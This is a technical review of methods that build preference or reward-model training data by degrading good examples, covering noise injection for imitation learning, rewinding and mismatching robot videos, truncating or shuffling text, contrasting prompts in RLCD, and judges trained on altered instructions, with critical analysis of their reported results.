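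r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

This calculation doesn't use the noise levels. If the outer rewards are 10 and 0, the middle one is 5, whether its noise level is 1% or 99%.

The proof treats the three rewards as numbers that can be set independently, but a neural network computes them from its input and can't easily give very different scores to two rollouts that look almost the same. D-REX's noise levels were also spaced almost evenly, so the extreme case didn't arise in its experiments. The halfway result would still be wrong wherever performance falls unevenly, for example if the first quarter of the noise causes most of the drop.

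The paper's method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), replaces the ranking with a curve. It begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations together with a reward function that tries to tell the two apart. SSRR runs the policy at 21 noise levels from 0 to 1 and scores the rollouts with this first reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

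S(ε) = c / (1 + e^(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀.

Here c sets the height of the drop, k its steepness and direction, x₀ its midpoint and y₀ its base level. Finally, SSRR trains a new reward function whose total over each rollout is as close as possible to S(ε), and trains an agent on this new reward. The first reward varies erratically between rollouts, and the curve smooths this out.

SSRR's S-curve goes in only one direction, so it can't represent performance that falls and then recovers. SSRR measures how fast behaviour gets worse as noise increases, but it still assumes that more noise never improves behaviour.

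Chen and colleagues, who developed SSRR, report that the rewards it learned correlated closely with the true ones, averaging 0.941 for HalfCheetah and 0.970 for Ant, a four-legged robot. These figures depend on a variant of AIRL that adds noise during the first stage so that the first reward covers more situations. With ordinary AIRL, the correlation was 0.917 for HalfCheetah but only 0.615 for Ant.

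Survival time can also inflate such figures. If a run ends when the robot falls, longer runs have higher true scores, so even a constant reward, summed over each run, correlates almost perfectly with those scores. The SSRR researchers switched off early ending for this reason.

*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) keeps D-REX's ranking loss and adds a second loss that trains the network to represent how far apart two noise levels are. Its agents scored higher than SSRR's and D-REX's on simulated robots, averaged over three random seeds.

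The exact curve may matter less than SSRR's argument implies. In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the method on HalfCheetah and Hopper without the curve, training the new reward to match AIRL's scores directly. The resulting agents did worse than the demonstrations on both robots, and all three HalfCheetah runs ended with negative scores, so information about noise was essential.

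They then replaced the S-curve with a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential. On Hopper, the S-curve averaged 1,917, the line 2,447 and the exponential 2,529. On HalfCheetah, the S-curve did best, averaging 1,149, but its three runs differed so much that the comparison means little.

Curves that Cui and colleagues made up did even better on HalfCheetah. A straight line from 1 at no noise to 0 at full noise led to an average score of 4,947, and all four made-up curves averaged at least 2,045. On the straight line, the reward at half noise is halfway between the two ends, as it would be in a ranking of three evenly spaced levels.

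Cui and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from a steep drop in reward when noise enters. They tested a simpler method, Aux-AIRL, which only separates rollouts above a certain noise level from those below it. It scored 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for AIRL alone. They point out that both tasks reward running faster, which may make it unusually easy to extrapolate from slow runs to fast ones.

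Cui and colleagues' results also cast doubt on correlation with the true reward as a measure of success. In one of their HalfCheetah runs, the S-curve reward had a correlation of 0.969, but the agent trained on it scored −699. In another, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.955, and the agent scored 2,419. The original SSRR experiments used this correlation to pick one reward function out of five, which may be a poor way to choose and isn't possible for a user who doesn't have the true reward.

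### Degrading the learner instead of its actions

Random actions produce only some kinds of bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a cheetah acting at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards gets even less reward. No amount of noise will reliably make the cheetah run backwards, so a ranking by noise level contains little information about the worst behaviour.

Their alternative, Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression (S3RR), damages the learning process. It trains a separate AIRL policy for each level of degradation, then fits a curve and a new reward as SSRR does. They tried three kinds of damage:

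- The policy learns from ten, six, three or one demonstrations.
- The networks have between five layers and one, with only four units per layer for HalfCheetah and eight for Ant.
- A penalty on the size of the network's weights, which pushes many of them to zero, rises from 0.01 to 100 in tenfold steps.

Each of these should make the policy worse, but raising the penalty did not do so steadily. The policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 acted randomly. S3RR had assigned degradation levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 to the penalties of 1, 10 and 100, so it ranked a good policy as the worst, below one that acted randomly. The designer assigns one level to each training run, so a run with an unexpected result puts all of its rollouts in the wrong place in the ranking.

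Degraded data can also fail to make a model worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) corrupted some of the worked solutions from which a model learned modular addition. In some intermediate settings, behavioural cloning learned faster or better with a little corruption than with clean data. The paper's explanation is that mild noise exposes the learner to situations slightly off the usual path, so it can cope with them later. Heavier corruption in long solutions spoiled most of the examples and made the model worse.

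The table compares S3RR with noise injection and gives correlations averaged over five trials. Chen and colleagues trained each agent with the reward function that had the highest correlation, so the scores again depend on a choice that a user couldn't make.

| Degradation | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah score | Ant correlation | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
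| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Best demonstration | | 1,246 | | 1,559 |

On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to more than six times the score of the best demonstration, but on Ant it gave the lowest correlation of the three. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single degradation suits every task. A designer would have to find out which one works, and the obvious way is to measure true performance.

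All three S3RR agents on Ant reached only 61% of the best demonstration's score. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower correlations may be responsible, but they leave the cause open. Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because it ranged from 0.741 to 0.941 across the three rewards while the scores were almost identical. On HalfCheetah, the rewards from fewer demonstrations and from noise had nearly equal correlations, but one agent scored five times as high as the other.

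*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that would account for this. An agent that optimizes a partly wrong reward moves away from the behaviour the reward was trained on, towards poor behaviour that scores highly on that reward. A correlation measured on existing trajectories doesn't reveal this, because those trajectories don't include the agent's eventual behaviour.

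Judging by their Ant scores, these three agents may have hardly moved. In the standard version of the task, the robot earns one point per step for staying upright, so an ant that stayed almost still for 1,000 steps would score about as much as they did.

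## Cutting, reordering and mismatching good examples

Injecting noise requires a policy and somewhere to run it. A designer who has only recorded videos or finished texts can instead degrade them by cutting off the end, reordering the parts, or pairing them with the wrong task, all of which a program can do to a million examples.

Mismatching changes the instruction and leaves the example untouched. A video of a robot closing a drawer is labeled a success under the instruction "close the drawer" and a failure under "pick up the cup".

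### Playing a success backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for robot arms without any recordings of failure. At each frame, the model receives the instruction and the video so far, and predicts progress on a scale from 0 to 1. In a successful video of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T.

A model trained only on successes could learn that progress always rises, so the researchers also give it videos that turn back. They pick a random frame i, keep the video up to that point, and add the k frames before it in reverse order:

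o₁, …, o_i, o_(i−1), …, o_(i−k).

When ReWiND reverses a T-frame video at frame i, the target falls to (i − t)/T at t frames after the turn. For example, if a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup plays to frame 60 and then rewinds 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and falls to 0.40, and the robot seems to grasp the cup and then lose it. ReWiND also pairs instructions with unrelated videos and gives every frame a target of 0. These targets are constructed labels in the form of scores.

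Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 17 simulated tasks that were not in its training data, using failures, near-successes and successes from policies that were still learning. The rank correlation between the model's rewards and the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking, averaged 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it.

The researchers also had to stop the model from predicting progress by counting frames. It is a transformer, a type of network that normally receives a marker of each frame's position, which makes counting possible. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame. When the researchers marked every frame, the rewards followed progress in unseen successful videos more closely (0.85, up from 0.79), so a test on successful videos alone would have favoured that version, but the score for ranking failures and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

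In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) make some preference pairs by rewinding successful videos. The chosen clip plays part of the video forwards. The rejected clip either plays forwards and then partly back, or plays the whole stretch in reverse. For mismatched pairs, they take two videos with different instructions, pick one instruction at random, and mark its video as chosen. They also pair successes with real failures, using the outcome labels in existing datasets.

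Robometer reduces every clip to eight frames so that a model can't infer the label from the clip's length. It draws half of its mismatched pairs from within a single dataset, where the two videos are more likely to share a robot, a room and a camera angle. In the other half, a model may still be able to infer the label from the scene.

The researchers removed one source of pairs at a time and tested the resulting models on real robots in unseen scenes. The table gives Kendall's τ and the average difference in final score between successes and failures. Kendall's τ is 1 when every pair of attempts is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed.

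| Training pairs | Ranking (τ) | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| No real failures | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| No mismatched tasks | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| No rewinding | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.643 means about 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.480 means 74%. Removing rewinding did more harm than removing the real failures, which is good evidence for the method. The comparison is slightly uneven, because rewinding works on any successful video while only some of the datasets contain failures. Rewound clips also have falling progress targets, so the preference labels may not account for all of the benefit.

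Mismatched pairs seem to be much easier to judge than pairs that differ in quality. Robometer picked the right video in 97.6% of comparisons between different tasks, but in 82.5% of comparisons between better and worse attempts at the same task.

### Changing the instruction or stopping early

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the video and changes the instruction. Its reward model scores a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The method starts from successful demonstrations, which all score 5. GPT-5 mini describes a video and plans how an instruction could fit it less well. A smaller language model then writes one new instruction for each score from 1 to 4. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get "place pepper in the shelf", which it partly satisfies, or "clean the pot on the stove", which it doesn't satisfy at all.

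They also truncate the videos at early, middle and late points while keeping the original instruction. GPT-5 mini checks every relabelled or truncated example and rejects those whose score doesn't fit. The labels therefore depend partly on a judge, but it can only reject labels produced by relabelling or truncation.

Because the same video appears with good and bad instructions, the model can't predict the score from the scenery alone. It could still predict it from the wording, since a language model wrote the failing instructions and people wrote most of the successful ones. Lee and colleagues told the language model to match the original style, which reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it. Truncated videos also help, because they pair an original instruction with a low score.

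The ablations measured average error on the five-point scale, so lower is better. The "real attempts" come from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials scored by human evaluators.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No truncated videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No constructed negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Constructed negatives reduced the overall error by 42% but made no meaningful difference on the real attempts. The rest of the benchmark consists of successful demonstrations and negatives from the same pipeline as the training data, though people checked them. Much of the improvement may therefore come from recognising manufactured failures.

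Lee and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. They argue that constructed negatives teach the model about failure on robots other than the one type RoboArena covers. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the benchmark has no natural failures from other robots. All three models had also trained on thousands of real RoboArena attempts, so the constructed negatives had less to add on RoboArena.

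### How the reward models handle real failures

All three reward models can train real robots. An hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. In addition to the learned reward, the robot received a bonus each time a person signalled success. In simulation, policies that received only the bonus hardly ever succeeded, which suggests that the learned reward was essential.

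Training with rewards from RoboReward raised success from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. The same training with rewards from a person reached 75% and 90%.

Liang and colleagues compared RoboReward with Robometer on a task where a robot puts a bowl on a table. Success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. They report that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Training on examples with changed instructions should prevent this mistake, so its effect did not fully generalize to a new scene.

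ReWiND also did poorly in new scenes. When Liang and colleagues retrained it on their own collection of a million videos, its τ on unseen scenes was 0.01, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had seen its score on their own ranking test fall from 0.82 to 0.18 when they left out demonstrations from the environment where the robot would work. Robometer, which also uses rewinding, starts from a large pretrained vision-language model and ranks attempts in new scenes fairly well. Rewinding apparently needs either that kind of pretraining or examples from the robot's environment.

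A more basic limit is that every frame of a rewound video comes from a success. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that spilled some nuts while pouring them from a cup onto a plate. ReWiND's reward kept rising during the spill. The coverage assumption fails here because no successful video shows nuts scattered beside the plate, whether it is played forwards or backwards.

Tian and colleagues compared ReWiND and two other kinds of reward model with human rankings of real attempts. The three models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tool-use tasks. Since all three got worse on the harder tasks, rewinding can't be the only cause of the drop. The researchers want robotics groups to collect and publish their failures instead of filtering them out.

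*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains its model only on successes, with no negative examples. The model learns to predict how the scene should change over the next moments, as a direction and a distance in a vision model's feature space. The reward depends on how well the actual change matches the prediction. A change in exactly the right direction but twice the expected size scores 0.5, less a penalty of 0.15. A spill can score badly even if no training video shows one, because it differs from the predicted change. The model predicts only one outcome for each situation, though, so a good but unusual way of doing the task might also score badly.

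### The same operations on text

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) applies all three operations to text in equal parts. The chosen text is the original continuation of a prompt. The rejected text is the original cut off halfway, usually mid-clause, the original with its sentences in random order, or the continuation of a different prompt. Each operation can teach a model something useful, but a much simpler rule also predicts the labels correctly.

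| Operation | What it can teach | Simpler rule for text | Simpler rule for robot videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Completeness | Prefer longer texts, or texts that end in a full stop | Prefer longer clips |
| Changed order | Coherence | Reject broken syntax, if the words are shuffled | Reject motion that looks reversed |
| Mismatch | Relevance | Count the words shared with the prompt | Check whether the scene fits the instruction |

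Haque and colleagues shuffle whole sentences, which leaves the syntax within each sentence intact. The reward model therefore has to detect problems in how the sentences follow one another, such as a "she" that comes before the girl's name or a "once upon a time" in the third sentence. This is closer to judging coherence than detecting scrambled words is.

Combining cutting, reordering and mismatching doesn't remove the shortcuts. A reward model that simply prefers longer text ranks every truncated pair correctly, ties on shuffled pairs and ranks about half of the mismatched pairs correctly, so this preference still lowers the training loss. The model can also learn a separate shortcut for each operation.

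Haque and colleagues trained five small language models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, separately on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text. In each of these 15 runs, they trained a reward model on the constructed pairs and then used PPO to raise the language model's reward score. The score rose significantly in three runs, but one of these gains only just reached significance, which could easily happen by chance in 15 tests. The largest gain came from a 410-million-parameter model on stories. Its outputs after PPO had an estimated 60% chance of outscoring its earlier ones. The score fell significantly in one run, which used the same model on Wikipedia text.

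The researchers conclude that PPO helps when the model already writes fluently and the reward model gives a useful signal. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and suggest that it should be below 20. Every gain above 0.2 points came from a model below that threshold. But three of the eight runs below it didn't improve. All three used news articles, and none of the five news runs improved. Sentences in a news report often make sense on their own, so shuffling them may do less damage, but the researchers didn't test the operations separately.

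These results are weak evidence that the writing improved, because the reward model that scored the outputs was trained on the constructed pairs. The paper also measures word overlap between the outputs and the original continuations. This overlap fell in all three runs with significant gains, most sharply on Wikipedia text, from 0.206 to 0.141. The reward model had learned to prefer the originals to everything else, yet raising its score moved the outputs further from them. The drop doesn't prove that quality fell, since a good continuation can differ from the original.

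### What a truncated pair can't teach

In ordinary preference data, much of the evidence for which answer is better comes early. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both answers in each pair to the same fraction of their length and trained reward models on what was left. For one dataset, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 75.9% using full answers, 76.4% using the first 40% of each answer and 69.9% using the first quarter. For another, keeping only the first half of each answer raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

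They illustrate this with the question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. One answer opens with the right number and the other with the wrong one, so the first sentence is enough to show which answer is correct.

A truncated pair has the opposite structure, since its two members are identical up to the cut. The effect is easy to calculate for DPO. Let p be the shared opening and s the rest of the original answer, and suppose the truncated answer closes with the usual end-of-text marker. The probability of each answer is the probability of p times the probability of what follows, so p cancels when DPO subtracts one log-probability from the other:

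L = −log σ( β log(π(s | x, p) / π₀(s | x, p)) − β log(π(end | x, p) / π₀(end | x, p)) ).

The loss makes the original ending more likely and stopping at the cut less likely. It doesn't train the model to choose any of the words before the cut. If the truncated answer has no end marker, the loss no longer discourages stopping there, and the pair only teaches the model to copy the rest of the original.

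Truncation therefore teaches a model nothing about how to begin an answer, including whether to give the right number, refuse a dangerous request or admit that it doesn't know. Shuffling and mismatching create early differences, but in order and topic. An off-topic continuation doesn't show the model what an on-topic but incorrect answer looks like.

Truncated pairs direct training to the later part of an answer, but all they teach about that part is to keep going. Teaching a model to finish an answer well takes a rejected version with a bad ending, such as the faulty continuations in Step-Controlled DPO. Truncated pairs are therefore a limited complement to ordinary ones, even if Qi and colleagues are right to worry about training that mainly changes the first few words, which they think may improve test scores while moving models further from human values.

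### When the shorter or earlier version is better

Robot recordings often continue after the task is done, while the arm returns to its resting position. In one of Robometer's datasets, the task is usually complete after 70% of the recording. A clip that stops at 80% therefore usually shows the finished task, but a rule that treats every truncated clip as incomplete would rate it lower than the full recording. The truncated clip may even be better if the robot knocks something over on its way back. Rewinding the last tenth of the recording has a similar problem, because the arm moves but the object stays where it should be.

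Liang and colleagues handle this by watching ten videos from each dataset and marking when the task is complete. They set a cut-off by which nine of the ten have finished, and count everything after it as full progress. This human judgement takes about two minutes per dataset and covers thousands of labels. Most videos finish somewhat before the cut-off, so some completed frames still get a target below 1.

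Some tasks look the same in both directions, so reversing a video of one produces a rejected clip that is no worse than the chosen clip. A reversed video of a robot stirring a pot still shows it stirring, and wiping a table backwards cleans it just as well.

Labels on mismatched pairs can also be wrong. "Close the door" and "shut the door" are worded differently, but a video of one satisfies the other, so a program that compares only the wording would wrongly label it a failure. RoboReward guards against this with prompts that forbid new instructions that the original task already fulfils. If neither answer in a pair fits the question, neither should be labelled better, though the pair can still be used to train a reward model to score both equally.

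Truncating a text answer improves it if the first two sentences give the solution and the next three only repeat it and offer further help. Labelling the full version as better then adds to the bias towards length that labels from judges often already have.

Cutting in the middle of a clause, as Haque and colleagues do, largely avoids such false labels, because even a padded answer gets worse when it breaks off mid-sentence. But the broken sentence also shows which answer was rejected. Cutting at the end of a sentence is harder to detect, but it is more likely to leave the answer no worse than before. Removing the last step of a recipe, such as baking the dough, avoids both problems because the text still ends properly but the recipe is incomplete. However, the designer has to know which sentences matter, and the rejected recipe can still be identified by its shorter length.

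## Answers written under a worse prompt

A designer can have a language model write the rejected answer from scratch, under a prompt designed to make it worse, instead of truncating or shuffling a good answer. The result is usually complete and fluent, but the designer has to rely on the model to write an answer that is actually worse.

Yang and colleagues brought this idea to preference training in 2023 with RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation). They wanted to fix a weakness of training with AI feedback, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a model picks the better one. The two answers are often about equally good, so a weak model's choice between them is close to random.

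### One model, two prompts

RLCD creates two contrasting prompts by adding a short description, such as "ethical response" or "unethical response", to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It labels the answer to the positive prompt as chosen and uses the pairs to train a reward model for PPO. Both answers come from the same model, so the method doesn't need a stronger or weaker one.

The prompts should make the answers differ as much as possible in the desired quality, to support the order assumption, but be worded similarly, to protect the isolation assumption. Yang and colleagues found that similar wording often deserves more attention than strong contrast, because RLCD was sensitive to very small cues in the prompts. To widen the gap between answers, they also tagged the assistant's earlier turns with the opposite description, so an ethical answer follows turns marked as unethical.

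In one example from the RLCD paper, a user wants to ruin someone's reputation and asks for help with a damaging claim. Under AI feedback, both answers helped. One suggested posting the claim as a tweet, the other suggested wording it more generally, and the judge gave the second a 58% chance of being better. Under RLCD, the chosen answer warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences for the victim. The rejected answer told the user to go ahead, even though nothing justified the claim.

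Small choices of wording still affected the results. When the prompts mentioned politeness, the trained model soon learned to open most of its answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those mentions. When the prompts mentioned only harmlessness, the contrast between them didn't convey that answers should also be helpful, and the model often gave irrelevant answers, since a meaningless reply is an easy way to avoid harm.

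### How well RLCD worked

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on harmlessness, helpfulness and writing story outlines, with about 40,000 prompts for each. They always trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, but used either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B to write the training answers. For comparison, they trained other models with AI feedback, where the model that wrote the answers also judged them.

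When a 7B model generated the preference data, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to AI-judged training on harmlessness by 84.8% to 15.2% over 1,000 test prompts. People who rated 200 of the comparisons also favoured RLCD, by 5.62 to 3.38 on a scale where the two scores add up to nine. When a 30B model generated the data, RLCD's lead was smaller, at 60.3% to 39.7% in GPT-4's judgments and 4.71 to 4.29 in the human ratings.

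At 7B, RLCD was compared with a weak baseline. The reward model trained on AI-judged labels matched human harmlessness labels on only 35.6% of 2,000 pairs, which is worse than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may respond to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. RLCD's reward model matched the human labels on 52.4% of pairs, barely better than chance. On helpfulness, the two were much closer, at 64.4% for RLCD and 60.6% for AI feedback.

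The reward model agreed with human labels only 52.4% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred the model trained with it to the original LLaMA-7B on harmlessness in 82.8% of comparisons. The reward model may have ranked many close pairs incorrectly and still given low scores to openly toxic answers, which would be enough for PPO to make such answers less likely. The researchers note that human labels also contain errors.

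They also trained LLaMA-7B to imitate only the chosen answers, which came from the positive prompts. With 7B data, human raters found this model about as harmless as RLCD's (4.49 against 4.51) but much less helpful on the helpfulness prompts (3.27 against 5.73). GPT-4 rated RLCD's model better on harmlessness, so it isn't clear how much the rejected answers contributed to harmlessness.

RLCD's gain in helpfulness may come partly from longer answers. Its answers averaged 118 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 35 for AI-judged training and 34 for imitation. Yang and colleagues argue that longer answers are often more helpful, as they are in some of the paper's examples, but raters who generally favoured longer answers would produce the same result.

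### The same pairs with new labels

RLCD differs from AI feedback in both how it produces answers and how it labels them. To separate these two effects, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs and had the model that wrote them relabel them with the judging prompts from AI feedback. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred RLCD to ordinary AI feedback and to this relabelled version.

| Task | AI feedback, 7B | Relabelled, 7B | AI feedback, 30B | Relabelled, 30B |
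|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 86.0% | 60.3% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 86.3% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 88.8% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

The relabelling test is the best evidence on constructed labels, because the answers are the same and only the labels differ. With 7B data, constructed labels won by 86% to 14% on harmlessness, so LLaMA-7B was evidently much better at writing a worse answer on request than at recognising one. With 30B data, constructed labels won by only 54.6% to 45.4% on harmlessness, and judged labels won by 63.6% to 36.4% on story outlines. Only GPT-4 evaluated the relabelled version's outlines, though. Human raters slightly preferred RLCD's outlines to those from 30B AI feedback, but they didn't rate the relabelled version.

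RLCD's results against the relabelled pairs are mostly close to its results against AI feedback, which suggests that relabelled pairs and ordinary AI-judged pairs produced about equally good models. Giving the judge more clearly separated answers therefore seems to have helped little. This is evidence against the idea that AI feedback fails mainly because the two answers are too similar. RLCD's advantage seems to come mostly from its labels.

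Better judging prompts also narrowed the gap. When the researchers gave LLaMA-30B a few worked examples of judging, its reward model's agreement with human harmlessness labels rose from 45.7% to 57.0%, just above the 55.9% for RLCD at that size. The model trained with this reward model beat RLCD's on harmlessness by 57.9% to 42.1%. But it gave much the same apology in response to many different requests. For example, it told a user who had just flown to Atlanta that it wasn't sure how to help. The worked examples dealt only with harmlessness, so the judged labels had the same problem as RLCD's narrow prompts.

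### How good a judge has to be

An appendix to the RLCD paper contains a simple model of the choice between judged and constructed labels. Suppose each answer has a true amount of the desired quality, which varies around the average for its prompt with a standard deviation of 1. An AI judge perceives the quality of each answer with an independent random error, whose standard deviation is σ. If both answers come from the same prompt, the judge labels the pair correctly with probability

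1/2 + arctan(1/σ)/π.

For σ = 1, this is 75%. A constructed label doesn't involve the judge. If the average quality under the positive prompt is higher by d, the label is correct with probability

Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The label is right 50% of the time if the prompts make no difference, 75% at d = 0.95 and 98% at d = 3.

If the judge improves until σ is 0.2, it labels 94% of pairs correctly, and the prompts have to separate the answers by about 2.2 standard deviations for constructed labels to be as accurate. A larger separation leaves few close pairs from which the reward model could learn finer distinctions. Constructed labels have an advantage on the close pairs that remain. In the researchers' simulation with d = 3, they were right for 57.4% of pairs whose answers differed in quality by at most 0.2, while the judge with σ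 = 1 was right for 52.8% of such pairs from a single prompt.

RLCD's actual prompts seem to have separated the answers much less than this. Yang and colleagues checked the labels with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. By that measure, 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels and 68% of its helpfulness labels were correct with 7B data, and 60% and 74% with 30B data. Taken at face value, these figures correspond to a d between 0.14 and 0.91. Errors in the checking model probably make the separation look smaller than it was.

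In the same check, only 44% of the AI judge's harmlessness labels were correct at 7B and 46% at 30B. Random errors can't push accuracy below 50%, so LLaMA must have been biased in how it judged harm. The simple model leaves out such biases. A better language model or judging prompt may remove them, and constructed labels would then lose much of their advantage.

### A good answer to the wrong question

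A model asked directly for a bad answer may write one that is too obviously bad to be much use for training. One of RLCD's negative prompts for story outlines was subtler, with an opening that introduced an outline on a slightly different topic. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on a similar idea.

A language model answers the user's instruction, then writes a modified instruction that is closely related but different in meaning and gives a high-quality answer to that. The second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original instruction. For example, if a user asks what caused the stock market crash of 1929, the modified instruction might ask about its effects. A well-written account of the effects is still a poor answer to the user's question. A judge therefore can't identify the rejected answer by writing quality alone and has to compare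 each answer with the instruction.

Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train an AI judge that writes out its reasoning before it names the better answer. They started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and about 20,600 instructions from real users. For each pair, they collected 15 judgements and kept one whose verdict matched the constructed label. If none matched, they discarded the pair. They trained a new judge on the judgements they kept, then used it to judge the pairs again in the next round.

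This filter is lenient. A pair has a 79% chance of passing even if the judge reaches the constructed verdict in only one attempt out of ten on average. Any mislabelled pair that passes enters the training data along with reasoning for the wrong answer.

Over five rounds of training on constructed pairs, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs with known labels, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The researchers also trained the same starting model on 10,000 human-labelled examples from the HelpSteer2 dataset. After one round, that judge scored 85.6%, compared with 83.9% for the one trained on constructed pairs, but it levelled off at 87.0% in later rounds and was overtaken. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, so human labels could produce about the same accuracy as constructed pairs with a different kind of model.

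Altering the instruction also worked better than telling the model to answer badly. Wang and colleagues' judge reached 83.8% with altered instructions and 80.7% with deliberately bad answers.

The gains were uneven across RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on difficult chat questions and from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% on reasoning. A single round of training on human labels brought reasoning to 86.7%. Reasoning probably improved less because an answer to the wrong question can still be well reasoned, so the pairs contain few examples of faulty reasoning. A lack of reasoning questions can't explain the difference, since all the training instructions came from a reasoning category. Agreement with human judges on MT-Bench hardly changed, rising from 77.8% to 78.9%.

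### Later judges trained on altered instructions

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reuses about 17,600 of the altered-instruction pairs and adds about 4,100 pairs of solutions to math problems, in which the rejected solution reaches a wrong final answer. The judge first plans how to evaluate an answer and then follows the plan. DPO trains it to prefer plans and reasoning that lead to the verdict implied by how each pair was built. The judge scored 93.9% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a Self-Taught Evaluator.

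They also trained separate judges on 2,500 instructions of each kind. The judge trained on altered-instruction pairs scored 82.9% on difficult chat questions and 89.3% on reasoning, while the one trained on mathematical pairs scored 79.8% and 93.4%. Each judge was better than the other at finding the kind of flaw its training pairs contained, as the coverage assumption would suggest.

Much of the progress disappeared on JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge scores a point only if it picks the right answer in both orders of presentation. The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 48.3%, slightly less than the 50.3% for Llama-3.1-70B without training as a judge. Saha and colleagues' judge, which started from the same Llama model, scored only 50.9%. A version based on the newer Llama 3.3 improved more, from 48.6% to 56.6%.

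*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs, 17,000 of which had altered instructions. The judge earns a reward of 1 for picking the answer labelled better and 0 otherwise. Constructed labels let a program mark the judge's choice even when the request has no single right answer, such as a request for advice.

The 70-billion-parameter version improved from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench and from 65.7% to 72.9% on a test of whether answers are correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on a test of agreement with human preferences. The pairs evidently helped the judge find errors but barely improved its ability to predict which answers people like. That may be enough for a designer who wants a judge of correctness, but the relevance assumption is a problem if the judge is meant to predict users' preferences.

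DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, scored higher than this judge on five of the six tests, all except RewardBench. A model with better general reasoning can therefore judge better than one specially trained on constructed pairs, though it uses much more compute per judgement.

### Constructed labels when judges are good

Strong AI judges have probably removed most of the need for labels set by the prompt when training a language model directly. LLaMA-30B could already label RLCD's pairs about as well as the prompts did, and current judges are far more capable. Contrasting prompts may still be useful for getting varied answers, or for describing a character trait that a model's ordinary answers rarely show, but the designer can now have a judge check whether the contrast worked.

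*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows why such a check matters. For each of 60,850 prompts, the project's models wrote two answers under a plain system prompt and two under an instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive. The developers labelled the detailed answers as better because of the prompt that produced them. Gemini 3.5 Flash then scored all the answers, and the plain ones did better. For the smaller of the two models, the plain answer won on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. Excluding ties, 73% of that model's labels were wrong by the judge's scores.

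This doesn't refute RLCD, because a plain request isn't the opposite of a detailed one as "harmful" is of "harmless". The developers had guessed wrongly about what improves an answer, and without the judge they would have had no obvious way to notice. They dropped the constructed labels and chose pairs using judge scores and other measures together.

The researchers also required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, a mistake the judge did not prevent. As a result, DPO taught the models to write at length even when told not to. On a multiple-choice benchmark where the models were told to give only the letter of the answer, the share of replies that complied fell from 70% to 10%.

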